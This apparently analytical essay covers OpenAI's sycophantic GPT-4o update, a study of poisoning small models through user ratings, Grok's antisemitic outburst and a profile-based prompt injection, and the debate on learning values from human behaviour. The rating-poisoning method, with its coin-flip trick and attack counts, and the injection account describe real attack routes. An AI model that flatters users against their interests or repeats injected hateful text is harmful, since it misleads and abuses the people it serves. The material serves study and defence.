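OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its models. After training a model on examples of ideal answers, OpenAI has it write new answers to many messages. Several reward signals score these answers, and further training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for its models, and whether users like it.

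A user's thumbs-up can't score the new answers directly, because no user has seen them. Developers can get around this in four steps:

1. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on answers in their own chats.
2. The developer trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict how likely an answer is to get a thumbs-up.
3. The chatbot writes new answers. The developer combines the reward model's prediction for each one with the scores from the other signals.
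4. Training makes the answers with the best combined scores more likely.

Meta's researchers did this with "Love" reactions. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned thumbs into scores, but it does say that the relative weight of the signals shapes the model's behavior. In a simple version, the combined score is

$$R = (1-w)\,Q + w\,T$$

Here *T* is the predicted probability of a thumbs-up, *Q* is the score from all the other signals, and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer gives to ratings.

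Suppose a man writes that he is quitting his job tonight to open a food truck. The chatbot could call him brave and urge him to trust himself, or it could ask how many months he could live on his savings. The praise has a *Q* of 0.4 and a *T* of 0.9, while the question has a *Q* of 0.8 and a *T* of 0.6. If *w* is 0.2, the praise scores 0.50 and the question 0.76, so training favors the question. If *w* is 0.6, the praise scores 0.70 and the question 0.68, so training favors the praise. The developer's change to *w* reverses the result even though users' ratings stay the same.

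One such message would make little difference. But if users rate praise above good advice on thousands of messages about jobs, diets and quarrels, the model will become more likely to praise whatever people propose, including plans unlike any that users rated.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. The new version flattered people and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

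The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). OpenAI thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In the formula, *w* had become too large.

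It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI could have trained the same update without the new signal and compared the two models, but its account doesn't mention such a test.

The people who gave the ratings meant no harm. A man who gives a thumbs-up to encouragement about his food truck isn't asking the chatbot to encourage everyone else's plans. His rating records how he feels that evening, not whether he still has savings a year later. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The result was flattery rather than abuse like Tay's or Luda's, so a toxicity filter would have let most of it through.

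OpenAI's own tests missed the problem too. Its automatic tests of behavior generally showed good results, but none of those it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. However, OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained partly to win thumbs-up is likely to score well on them. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users, and later described this as "the wrong call."

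By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update. That night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Restoring it was fairly simple because OpenAI had trained the update as a separate version and still had the old one.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's personality or reliability block a release even when its metrics look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It didn't promise to stop training on ratings, which it still considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how much weight it has given ratings since then.

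### Can a few people steer a model with ratings?

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one malicious user among many can matter, at least for small models. Developers have often assumed that such a user hardly matters.

An attacker who can only rate answers must first get the chatbot to write the answer they want to reward. Hillel and colleagues did this by telling the chatbot to flip a coin. On heads, it should say that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle, and on tails, that no such species is known. The attacker then gives the heads answer a thumbs-up and the tails answer a thumbs-down.

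With the coin, the chatbot gives the attacker's answer only about half the time, which leaves room for training to make that answer more likely. If the attacker simply ordered the chatbot to say that wags exist, it would almost certainly do so, and training could hardly raise the probability further. The trick worked on GPT-5, a much stronger model, which gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time, though the researchers didn't train that model on the ratings.

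The method resembles Tay's "repeat after me", except that the attacker also rates the result. The rating can get a dictated sentence into the chatbot's training, and so into its conversations with other people. Nobody has shown that this could happen with Tay.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 rated answers, including 200 from the attacker. The other 1,800 stood in for ordinary feedback. They then asked questions without the coin flip and had the model choose between a true answer and the attacker's. It chose the false claim about wags 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a wag?" to the coin-flip instruction. For false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the stock market, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.

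The 51% may only mean that the attack made the model answer at random about whether wags exist, since random answers would be wrong half the time. Randomness is a less likely explanation for the financial news result. Even with only 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of malicious ratings, not on their share of the total. If this is also true of large commercial models, having many honest users offers little protection.

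One person who spent a minute on each rating could submit 200 in a little over three hours, but a cap of ten ratings per user would force the attacker to open 20 accounts.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer, as chatbots normally do. It had no effect for wags and financial news, even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings. In an early test with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, the false claims appeared in 16% of answers. The exception was insecure code, where only 200 malicious ratings led the model to skip a basic security check in 60% of its solutions.

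Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to give it a new belief. If so, abuse might be as easy to promote as insecure code, because models have usually seen plenty of insults in their training text. But the researchers didn't test abuse, and a commercial developer's safety signals would work against promoting it.

The effect was also much smaller with DPO, the training method that Optimus uses, although Hillel and colleagues call it comparable to their main results. It was 11% when the model chose between two answers and 5% when it wrote its own. Their experiments therefore show that a single user can steer a small model with ratings under some training methods, but not that anyone could do the same to ChatGPT.

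### What happened to Grok

Grok replies publicly on X when a user tags it in a thread. Jewish Insider reported that for hours on July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and described how to break into a user's home and assault him. When users asked about an account using the name Cindy Steinberg, Grok wrote, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." Anti-Semites use "every damn time" to suggest that Jews are behind whatever they are complaining about.

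xAI's explanation changed over the next few days, as Microsoft's had after Tay. On Tuesday, July 8, the company posted that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. It added that X's users helped it "update the model", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported. On Wednesday, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025).

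xAI gave its detailed account late on Friday, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to the code that runs Grok on X brought back some old instructions. The fault lasted 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot at about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI said it had found three harmful instructions through "ablations", which means removing parts of a system to see which ones matter, but it didn't include the results in its statement.

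One instruction told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of a post in its reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. xAI concluded that these instructions had made Grok prioritize matching the earlier posts over answering responsibly, and that Grok had reinforced hate speech already in the thread.

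Suppose Ann posts that people from Northtown are vermin, and Ben asks Grok in the same thread whether crime there has risen. Grok reads Ann's post before it answers. Normally it could ignore or dispute her remark. Under the old instructions, it was supposed to match her tone, so Ben might get a contemptuous answer about Northtown even though his question was neutral. Everyone who opened the thread could read that answer too. But someone who asked about Northtown in a thread without Ann's post would be unaffected.

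If this account is right, Grok didn't learn anything from its users that day. In an August letter to Congress, Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, wrote that "no alterations to model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning were involved." The numbers inside the model, called its weights, therefore stayed the same. Deleting the instructions would have stopped the mirroring without retraining.

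### Doubts about xAI's account

Outsiders couldn't confirm that the first of the three instructions had existed. xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompts after an episode in May, when the bot kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa and the company blamed an unauthorized change. Gruber (2025) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who pointed out that the line about offending people didn't appear in the published history. This doesn't disprove xAI's explanation, because the company said the instructions came from old code elsewhere in the system.

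xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions a few days earlier. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI told Grok over the July 4 weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The full line also required such claims to be well substantiated. xAI deleted the line after the outburst but didn't include it among the three instructions it blamed. Grok had the line for at least a day before the July 7 update, which suggests that it wasn't enough to cause the posts by itself, though it may have contributed. Several members of Congress asked in their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Rosen, Lankford and colleagues, 2025) whether tests before the July 4 release had shown any signs of anti-Semitism.

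Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was more likely than a bad instruction. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he said that relying on one line of a system prompt to prevent Nazi rhetoric would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape." He spoke before xAI gave its full explanation and had only the published line to go on. But there was some reason to suspect the training, because in June Musk had suggested retraining Grok. Musk had also asked X users for material that was "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", according to PolitiFact.

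Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025) reported that a group of House members raised a similar objection. They asked why people shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected patterns in Grok's training data and weights.

xAI and these critics could both be right, because they were partly answering different questions. Lim's letter concerns whether the model changed in July. The lawmakers were asking where its ability to write such things came from. An instruction to be blunt doesn't contain the phrase "every damn time", so Grok must have learned the phrase in earlier training or read it in somebody's post. Old training data could have supplied the anti-Semitism, and the restored instructions could have brought it out.

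Engadget also reported that some of Grok's Nazi references came without any prompting. Grok could still have been mirroring if a user asked an innocent question in a thread where somebody else had posted something hateful, though the lack of prompting seems to count against this. CBS News reported that users thought Grok was drawing on far-right troll accounts. Grok wrote that it had misidentified the supposed Steinberg, but sometimes made more anti-Semitic remarks about her later in the same conversation.

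xAI could test how much the posts mattered by running the same questions with the old instructions but without the hateful posts. It could also give the instructions and the whole threads to another company's model. If that model stayed civil, Grok's training would probably be part of the explanation.

### How far the comparison with Tay goes

Grok's outburst reminded many people of Tay, and by coincidence both episodes lasted about 16 hours.

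| | Tay, March 2016 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When the 16 hours began | At launch | With an update to an existing bot |
| How users influenced the output | Dictation, photo captions and ordinary messages | Their messages and other posts in the thread |
| Who composed the offensive text | Often the users | Apparently Grok, in most cases |
| Company's final explanation | An unnamed "vulnerability" | Three instructions, which it quoted |
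| Did the model change? | Unknown | No, according to xAI |
| Return | By accident, for a few minutes | Within days |

The comparison between Tay and Grok is weakest on what caused their behavior. Tay was new, so nobody can compare its replies on March 23 with earlier replies to the public. Grok had been replying on X for months, and its behavior changed within hours of an update. That timing is better evidence for a particular fault than anyone has for Tay.

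Tay's users had to discover the echo command and share it, whereas by xAI's account a hateful post in the thread could be enough to affect Grok, even if the post's author had no interest in chatbots. Some people did bait Grok, but when Musk complained about manipulation, he didn't mention that xAI's own software had included instructions for Grok to match what it read.

Grok also copied users' tone on ordinary days. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers about 1.1 million posts from conversations with Grok between March and October 2025. A classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic or obscene. Three people read these replies and found that Grok had rarely been abusive without encouragement. Users had usually asked it to play a character or had been aggressive themselves. In one thread, a user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water and then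 swore at Grok, which gave a scientific explanation full of swearing. Another flagged reply called the user a "dipshit" and referred to March 17 as "today", so Grok was insulting people almost four months before the faulty update.

The 0.09% is probably too low. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst replies before the team could collect them. They also gathered only about 150 conversations every six hours in July, which would be about 400 for the 16-hour fault. The classifier flagged no attacks on anyone's identity in seven months that included July 8. It may have missed remarks that contain no slur, like the one about Steinberg's surname.

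### Web pages, profiles and saved memory

Grok's posts of July 8 soon influenced a newer version through the web. xAI released that version, Grok 4, the next day. Willison (2025) reported that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and found the joke that it was called "MechaHitler". Nobody had deliberately trained Grok 4 on the joke, and deleting the old instructions couldn't remove it from other people's websites. xAI changed the system prompt again, telling Grok to base its answers on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of earlier versions.

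In August 2026, users fed Grok text in another way, by writing false accusations against Musk in their X profiles. Grok repeated the accusations in public and called for Musk to be killed, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026). Grok called this a prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a chatbot reads as information. A chatbot's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, but the article also reports that users had placed the claims in their profiles.

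This is close to Tay's echo command, because the users supplied the words and the bot published them under its own name. But it is harder to detect, because the user's own text isn't in the thread. Someone who saw only Grok's reply would have to think to check the user's profile, which the user could have changed by then.

Some chatbots save notes about a user and read them again in later conversations, so what the user says once can affect later answers. If Ann tells such a chatbot that she despises people from Northtown, it may save that. When she asks a month later where to rent an apartment, it may advise against Northtown and give reasons she would like to hear. The note doesn't change the model's weights, and deleting it would remove the effect. It also wouldn't affect answers to other users, who have their own notes.

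OpenAI wrote in its 2025 account that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a general increase. Neither OpenAI nor xAI seems to have since published a measurement of this effect.

One user's saved information normally stays out of other people's chats, but that depends on how the company stores it. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reported that Grok agents, which carry out tasks for their users, revealed a chief executive's bank balances and spending to colleagues on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agents had been sharing one cloud computer. No model had learned the balances, so retraining wouldn't have helped. Giving each user separate storage would prevent such leaks and keep Ann's notes away from Ben, though it wouldn't stop the chatbot from agreeing with Ann.

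## Do these episodes show that human behavior is a bad guide for AI?

Dictated tweets, couples' messages, thumbs-up ratings and posts on X are all records of what people do. Some researchers hope that AI systems can learn human values, as well as how to talk, from such records. Critics of this idea often cite Tay as a warning.

### The argument from imitation

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) give the most careful version of this criticism in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish two approaches to value alignment, which means making an AI system act in accordance with human values. In mimetic alignment, the system imitates what people do, say or report preferring. In anchored alignment, designers tie its behavior to things worth having for their own sake, such as honesty, fairness and health. For example, a mimetic machine would be only as honest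 as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, apart from exceptions such as lying to a would-be murderer.

Their case against mimetic alignment has two premises:

1. People often behave badly, so a system that copies them will too.
2. A fact about what people do never establishes, by itself, what anyone ought to do.

If both are true, copying people will produce some bad behavior, and the copying alone can't justify even the good behavior.

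To support the first premise, Kim and colleagues cite research showing that most people cheat a little. People also judge an act more harshly when they dislike its outcome. They tend to forget moral rules after breaking them, and an AI that imitated people perfectly would do the same.

The second premise says that it is a mistake to derive an "ought" from an "is". Philosophers often call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy, a name that goes back to G. E. Moore in 1903. Kim and colleagues' example is the argument "Few people tell the truth, therefore not telling the truth is ethical." They state the rule it breaks as

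$$\forall c\,\forall p\;\big(N_c \wedge G_c \rightarrow N_p\big)$$

If a set of premises fully supports a conclusion about what is right or what someone ought to do, at least one of those premises must also be about what is right. "Few people tell the truth" is only a report of what people do, so it can't by itself support a conclusion about whether lying is wrong.

Kim and colleagues accept that adding the missing premise, "machines ought to have our values," makes the argument valid. But they think the premise is self-defeating, because people know they will see bad behavior as well as good, and don't want even each other to have all the values they observe.

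These episodes are a strong argument against having machines copy people's behavior, but a weaker one against having machines share people's beliefs about right and wrong. A man who cheats on his taxes may well think that cheating is wrong, so a machine with his moral beliefs wouldn't have to cheat. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) point out a related ambiguity in the word "values". It can mean what people find desirable, which researchers can observe, or ethical principles, which researchers can't learn from observation alone.

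The 2018 paper presents Tay as the prime example of the fallacy and says that its replies "began to align" with what users sent. Nobody has documented such a change, but this hardly matters here, since repeating a dictated slogan and reusing an old tweet are both copying. A more serious problem is that nobody seems to have committed the fallacy by concluding that Tay should use slurs because people do. Microsoft had tried to filter them out. Tay is therefore good evidence for the first premise, that copying people means copying their faults, but no evidence for the second, which would be just as true if every user had behaved well.

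### Principles as an anchor

As an alternative, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose a hybrid in which ethical principles determine what must be true for an action to be right, and observation determines whether it is true. They describe a system's behavior as a set of action plans of the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do A." They then test each plan against three principles:

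- Generalization: the reasons for the plan must still make sense if everyone who has them acts on them.
- Utility: no other permissible plan would create more total well-being.
- Autonomy: the plan must not interfere with other people's ethical plans without their consent.

Their example of generalization is a thief who takes a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. For a person *a* with reasons *C* for an action *A*, the plan passes only if this is true:

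$$\Diamond_a P\Big(\forall x\,\big(C(x)\Rightarrow_x A(x)\big)\wedge C(a)\wedge A(a)\Big)$$

The arrow means that a person takes the reasons to justify the action. *P* means "it is physically possible that", and ◇<sub>*a*</sub> means "*a* can rationally believe that". So the thief must be able to believe that everyone could adopt his plan while his own reasons still applied. He can't, because shops would add security in response to so much theft, and then he wouldn't get away with it. A designer could check this by asking shop owners what they would do.

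Popular opinion can also matter in this scheme, but only as a fact that affects an action's consequences. In some places, drivers expect others to push into moving traffic from a side street, and they make room. Elsewhere, drivers consider this wrong and don't expect it, so it causes accidents. A designer of self-driving cars should find out which is true locally because it affects who gets hurt, but local approval doesn't by itself make the maneuver right.

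Kim and colleagues don't run these tests on Tay, but they would apply to it as well. A troll might dictate a slogan because he wants to see a company's chatbot post it and knows he can make it do so. His plan fails the generalization test for the same reason as the thief's. If everyone who wanted to do this did it, companies would remove the command. Tay's plan, to repeat a sentence because a user had asked, probably passes, since every chatbot could do that and people could still ask. But it fails the utility test, because the tweet amuses a few people and distresses many more. To establish that, a designer has to know how people react to such tweets.

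The proposal has two weaknesses. Kim and colleagues say they don't try to defend their principles in the paper, and the generalization test gives some odd results. For example, a woman who goes to the gym at 2 p.m. because it is empty seems to fail the test, since the gym wouldn't be empty if everyone with that reason came then. Kim and colleagues could answer that her real reasons are more complicated, perhaps that she would happily come at another time. But we look for a better description of her reasons only because we already think she has done nothing wrong. Applying the principles therefore depends partly on people's moral judgments, which the principles were supposed to replace.

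The other weakness is practical, because the part of the system that makes ethically relevant decisions would have to consist of explicit rules. That may suit a car, but New America notes that conversation has proved extremely hard to capture in rules, which is why developers turned to learning from data. A developer also couldn't easily separate a chatbot's ethical decisions from the rest of its small talk. For example, whether Luda's answer "I really hate it" was hateful depended entirely on the question.

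### Was Tay a mirror?

Many people drew the broader lesson that Tay had shown what humans are like. Loukides (2016), in *Learning from Tay*, put this most strongly the day after the launch, describing AI as "our own intelligence (or lack thereof) amplified." He thought people could teach an AI to do better only if they became better themselves. Some of the Twitter users Neff and Nagy studied agreed.

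Concluding from Tay that human behavior is a bad guide for AI would require a fair sample of people, and Tay didn't have one. Its users chose to write to a chatbot on Twitter, and some came because they had read in a forum thread what they could make it say. A post on Tay and XiaoIce from Santa Clara University criticized many news stories for ignoring this organized group and claiming that Tay just mirrored online conversation. A small group can also send a large share of the messages if its members write often enough.

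Luda's data came from a different kind of unrepresentative group. The couples had uploaded their chats to services such as an app that measures affection, and the response database contained only messages from women in their twenties. They weren't trying to corrupt anything, and people may be more honest in private than on Twitter, but private messages are full of jokes and bad moods that only the recipient can interpret. If a woman writes "I'm going to kill you" to her boyfriend for eating the last dumpling, he knows she is joking, but a stranger who gets the same sentence from a chatbot doesn't.

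Even if a chatbot learned from a perfectly representative sample of people, its replies wouldn't be a survey of their opinions. In *TayAndYou*, Merity recalls a chatbot that Google's researchers had trained on film and television subtitles. Asked what is immoral, it answered "the fact that you have a child." The press made much of the answer, but the program was essentially producing movie quotes at random, so the answer didn't show what screenwriters think of parents. Luda could likewise answer a question about lesbians with a complaint about moths, which wouldn't show what young Korean women think of lesbians.

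Merity concludes that Tay was a badly executed marketing experiment, not "a grand experiment about the human condition". Neff and Nagy also reject the idea that Tay mirrored humanity, because its designers didn't intend it to and the technology doesn't justify treating it that way. New America partly accepts the comparison, calling Tay "a mirror of sorts" whose image is "profoundly mediated".

New America's description seems the fairest, partly because of Merity's account of where the abuse came from. If much of it was already in Tay's data before the launch, as he argues, that part came from things people had written in public without a chatbot prompting them, not from the trolls of March 23. Those public posts are a somewhat better sample of ordinary online talk than the messages from Tay's users, though they still overrepresent people who post a lot.

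### The people who objected

If Tay's and Luda's slurs are evidence of what people are like, so are people's objections to them. Many people condemned the chatbots' abuse within hours or days. Zoe Quinn, whom Tay insulted, wrote that designers who don't ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" have failed. Critics of Luda objected on behalf of lesbians, disabled people and the couples whose messages it used.

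Neither the trolls nor the objectors were a random sample. Nobody polled the public about either chatbot, and some of Tay's fans complained when Microsoft toned it down. But an objection is better evidence of a person's values than a slur they told a chatbot to repeat. Someone who makes a chatbot praise Hitler may be a Nazi, or may think it is funny because everyone knows it is wrong, whereas someone who says the company should not have allowed it is stating a view about what is right.

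A defender of learning from people can therefore propose that AI learn from people's considered judgments instead of their raw talk. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) helps explain the difference by distinguishing several things an AI could align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those shown by what the person does), ideal preferences (roughly, those the person would have if well informed and thinking clearly), interests and values. Suppose a 15-year-old boy tells Tay to repeat a racist slogan, and it does. Tay has followed his instruction. His intention is to make his friends laugh, and his behavior shows that he prefers this to doing his homework. If he knew that a classmate would see the tweet and be afraid to come to school, he might wish he had never sent it. His values may already include not frightening people.

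Developers can collect considered judgments by showing people a reply with the message it answers and asking whether a chatbot should have sent it. Meta's paid raters did something similar for BlenderBot 3, with better results than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Sora, the woman in the moth example, would probably say at once that her sentence shouldn't go to a stranger who asks about lesbians, but nobody could have learned that from reading her messages.

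### Whose judgments count?

In their 2019 paper, Kim and colleagues agree that designers can keep bad behavior away from a machine, but point out that its norms then come from the designers' principles rather than from observation. They use the example of a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. The wheelchair behaved well because the pedestrians did, so the result depended on where someone chose to have it learn. If it had learned on a crowded New York street, they write, it might have become a "demon wheelchair" that jostled people out of its way.

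Leaving something out of the data is also a choice. Moral Machine, a website run by the MIT Media Lab, collected more than 30 million answers to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Researchers used the answers to estimate, for example, how much more weight people give to saving the young than the old. The dilemmas didn't mention race, so a car built on the answers wouldn't learn racial prejudice from them. Kim and colleagues argue that the answers aren't an accurate record of a culture, because they omit its racism. They argue that the answers aren't ethically justified either, because nobody has checked whether the other preferences are any better.

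Microsoft faced the same choice with XiaoIce. Zhou and colleagues report that the company collected conversations from millions of people and labeled each person as having a "desired" persona or not, based on whether the conversations contained things like swearing and bullying. Most of the desired users were young women, so Microsoft made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl. Microsoft was still imitating people, but it first decided which people to imitate. Its standard would reject a woman who swears while telling a friend about her father's death, and might accept a man who politely manipulates his girlfriend. It also doesn't follow that a polite chatbot should be a young woman because most polite users are, and critics of Luda thought that this kind of persona invited harassment.

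Choosing wiser judges doesn't solve the problem. In their 2021 paper, Kim and colleagues cite studies in which professional ethicists' moral intuitions were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant details as other people's. A developer who wants only unbiased judges must first know what counts as bias, so learning it from those judges would be circular. Careful deliberation can also go badly wrong. The 2018 paper gives the example of Pennsylvania's 1838 constitutional convention, where delegates voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

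The counter-reply shows that a developer must make at least one moral decision that data can't settle, but not that the decision must be based on Kim and colleagues' principles, which also need a justification. Gabriel thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true ones. Fairness is a moral standard too, so this doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is", but it gives ordinary people's judgments a much larger role. The delegates in Pennsylvania would have had trouble meeting this standard, because the Black men who lost the vote had no reason to endorse the result.

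### Did XiaoIce avoid the problem?

XiaoIce looks like a good test of whether Tay's users were unusual. It also took its replies from people, so it should have become hateful too if copying people were enough to cause that. After Tay's shutdown, Peter Lee wrote that some 40 million people in China were using XiaoIce, and it had caused no scandal like Tay's. That figure may be too high, since Fortune reported that XiaoIce had 40 million followers on the social network Weibo and chatted with 15 million of them, while Neff and Nagy give 20 million registered users. But even 15 million people over nearly two years had far more opportunities to corrupt a chatbot than Tay's users had in sixteen hours.

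Neff and Nagy write that the same code "became a racist sociopath" when Americans used it. Too much else differed for the comparison to show that American users caused this.

XiaoIce's conversations were less public than Tay's, so it may have sent many offensive replies that never became news. Trolls also have less reason to target a chatbot when they have no audience.

Censorship is harder to allow for because it could have helped XiaoIce in several ways. Peter Bright of Ars Technica, whom Santa Clara University quotes, suggested that China's tight control of speech, and users' fear of losing their accounts, might protect the bot. Fortune reported that XiaoIce had learned from a heavily censored web and that the authorities would probably have shut down trolls who targeted it. Censorship could also have suppressed reports of any failures, in which case the lack of a scandal would be weak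 evidence of what XiaoIce said.

XiaoIce's users also wanted something different. Many turned to it when they had lost a job or had a broken heart, while some of Tay's users wanted to see how offensive it could get. Microsoft had also been correcting XiaoIce for almost two years when it launched Tay, so comparing the two in March 2016 means comparing a mature product with a new one that had different users.

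Microsoft could have made a better comparison, because by 2018 it had released versions of XiaoIce under other names in Japan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The Japanese one, Rinna, ran on the messaging app LINE, outside China's censorship system. If Rinna and XiaoIce sent offensive replies about equally often in private chats, censorship probably wasn't what kept XiaoIce civil. Zhou and colleagues report that XiaoIce's conversations averaged 23 turns, but not how often its replies were offensive in any country.

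XiaoIce did eventually cause a scandal, though a mild one compared with Tay's. *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017) reports that the Chinese company Tencent took XiaoIce off its chat app in August 2017 after the chatbot said that its "China dream is to go to America". The app, QQ, had more than 800 million users, according to *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’* (Liu). Tencent also removed another company's chatbot, BabyQ, which had told users that it didn't love the Communist Party. Few Americans would consider either remark a reason to withdraw a chatbot. Whether a chatbot has misbehaved depends partly on who is judging, and here the judges were a company and a government whose standards many of XiaoIce's users may not have shared. A rule that AI should follow whatever standard prevails around it would have supported Tencent's decision.

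### Behavior, values and engineering

People who cite Tay or Luda as a warning about human behavior may be making any of three claims, and the evidence differs greatly from one claim to the next.

| Claim | Tay | Luda | XiaoIce |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in general are hateful | Little support, because its users weren't typical | Little support, because nobody knows how many of the stored messages were hateful | No clear evidence either way |
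| What people do doesn't show what is right | An illustration, not evidence | An illustration, not evidence | An illustration, not evidence |
| A chatbot that reuses people's words without adequate checks will sometimes be abusive | Strong support | Strong support | Compatible, since Microsoft filtered its data |

The claim that human behavior is a bad guide for AI needs a fair sample of that behavior, and neither Tay nor Luda had one. The tweets that users dictated to Tay and the forum guides to harassing Luda are enough to support the much weaker claim that some people will abuse a chatbot if they can.

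The claim about values is a point of logic, so no chatbot could confirm or refute it. Even if Tay had spent its sixteen hours repeating compliments, the compliments alone wouldn't have shown that people ought to be kind. Luda is the more useful example. Sora's complaint about moths did no harm until Luda reused it, which shows that even harmless behavior is a poor guide when a machine copies it without the reasons behind it.

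The engineering claim has the best support because it doesn't depend on whether most people are kind. One troll with an echo command, or one ambiguous sentence in a database of 100 million, is enough to make a chatbot say something offensive. Loukides was therefore too pessimistic. Microsoft could have prevented many of Tay's worst tweets by removing the echo command, even if Twitter users had behaved no better.
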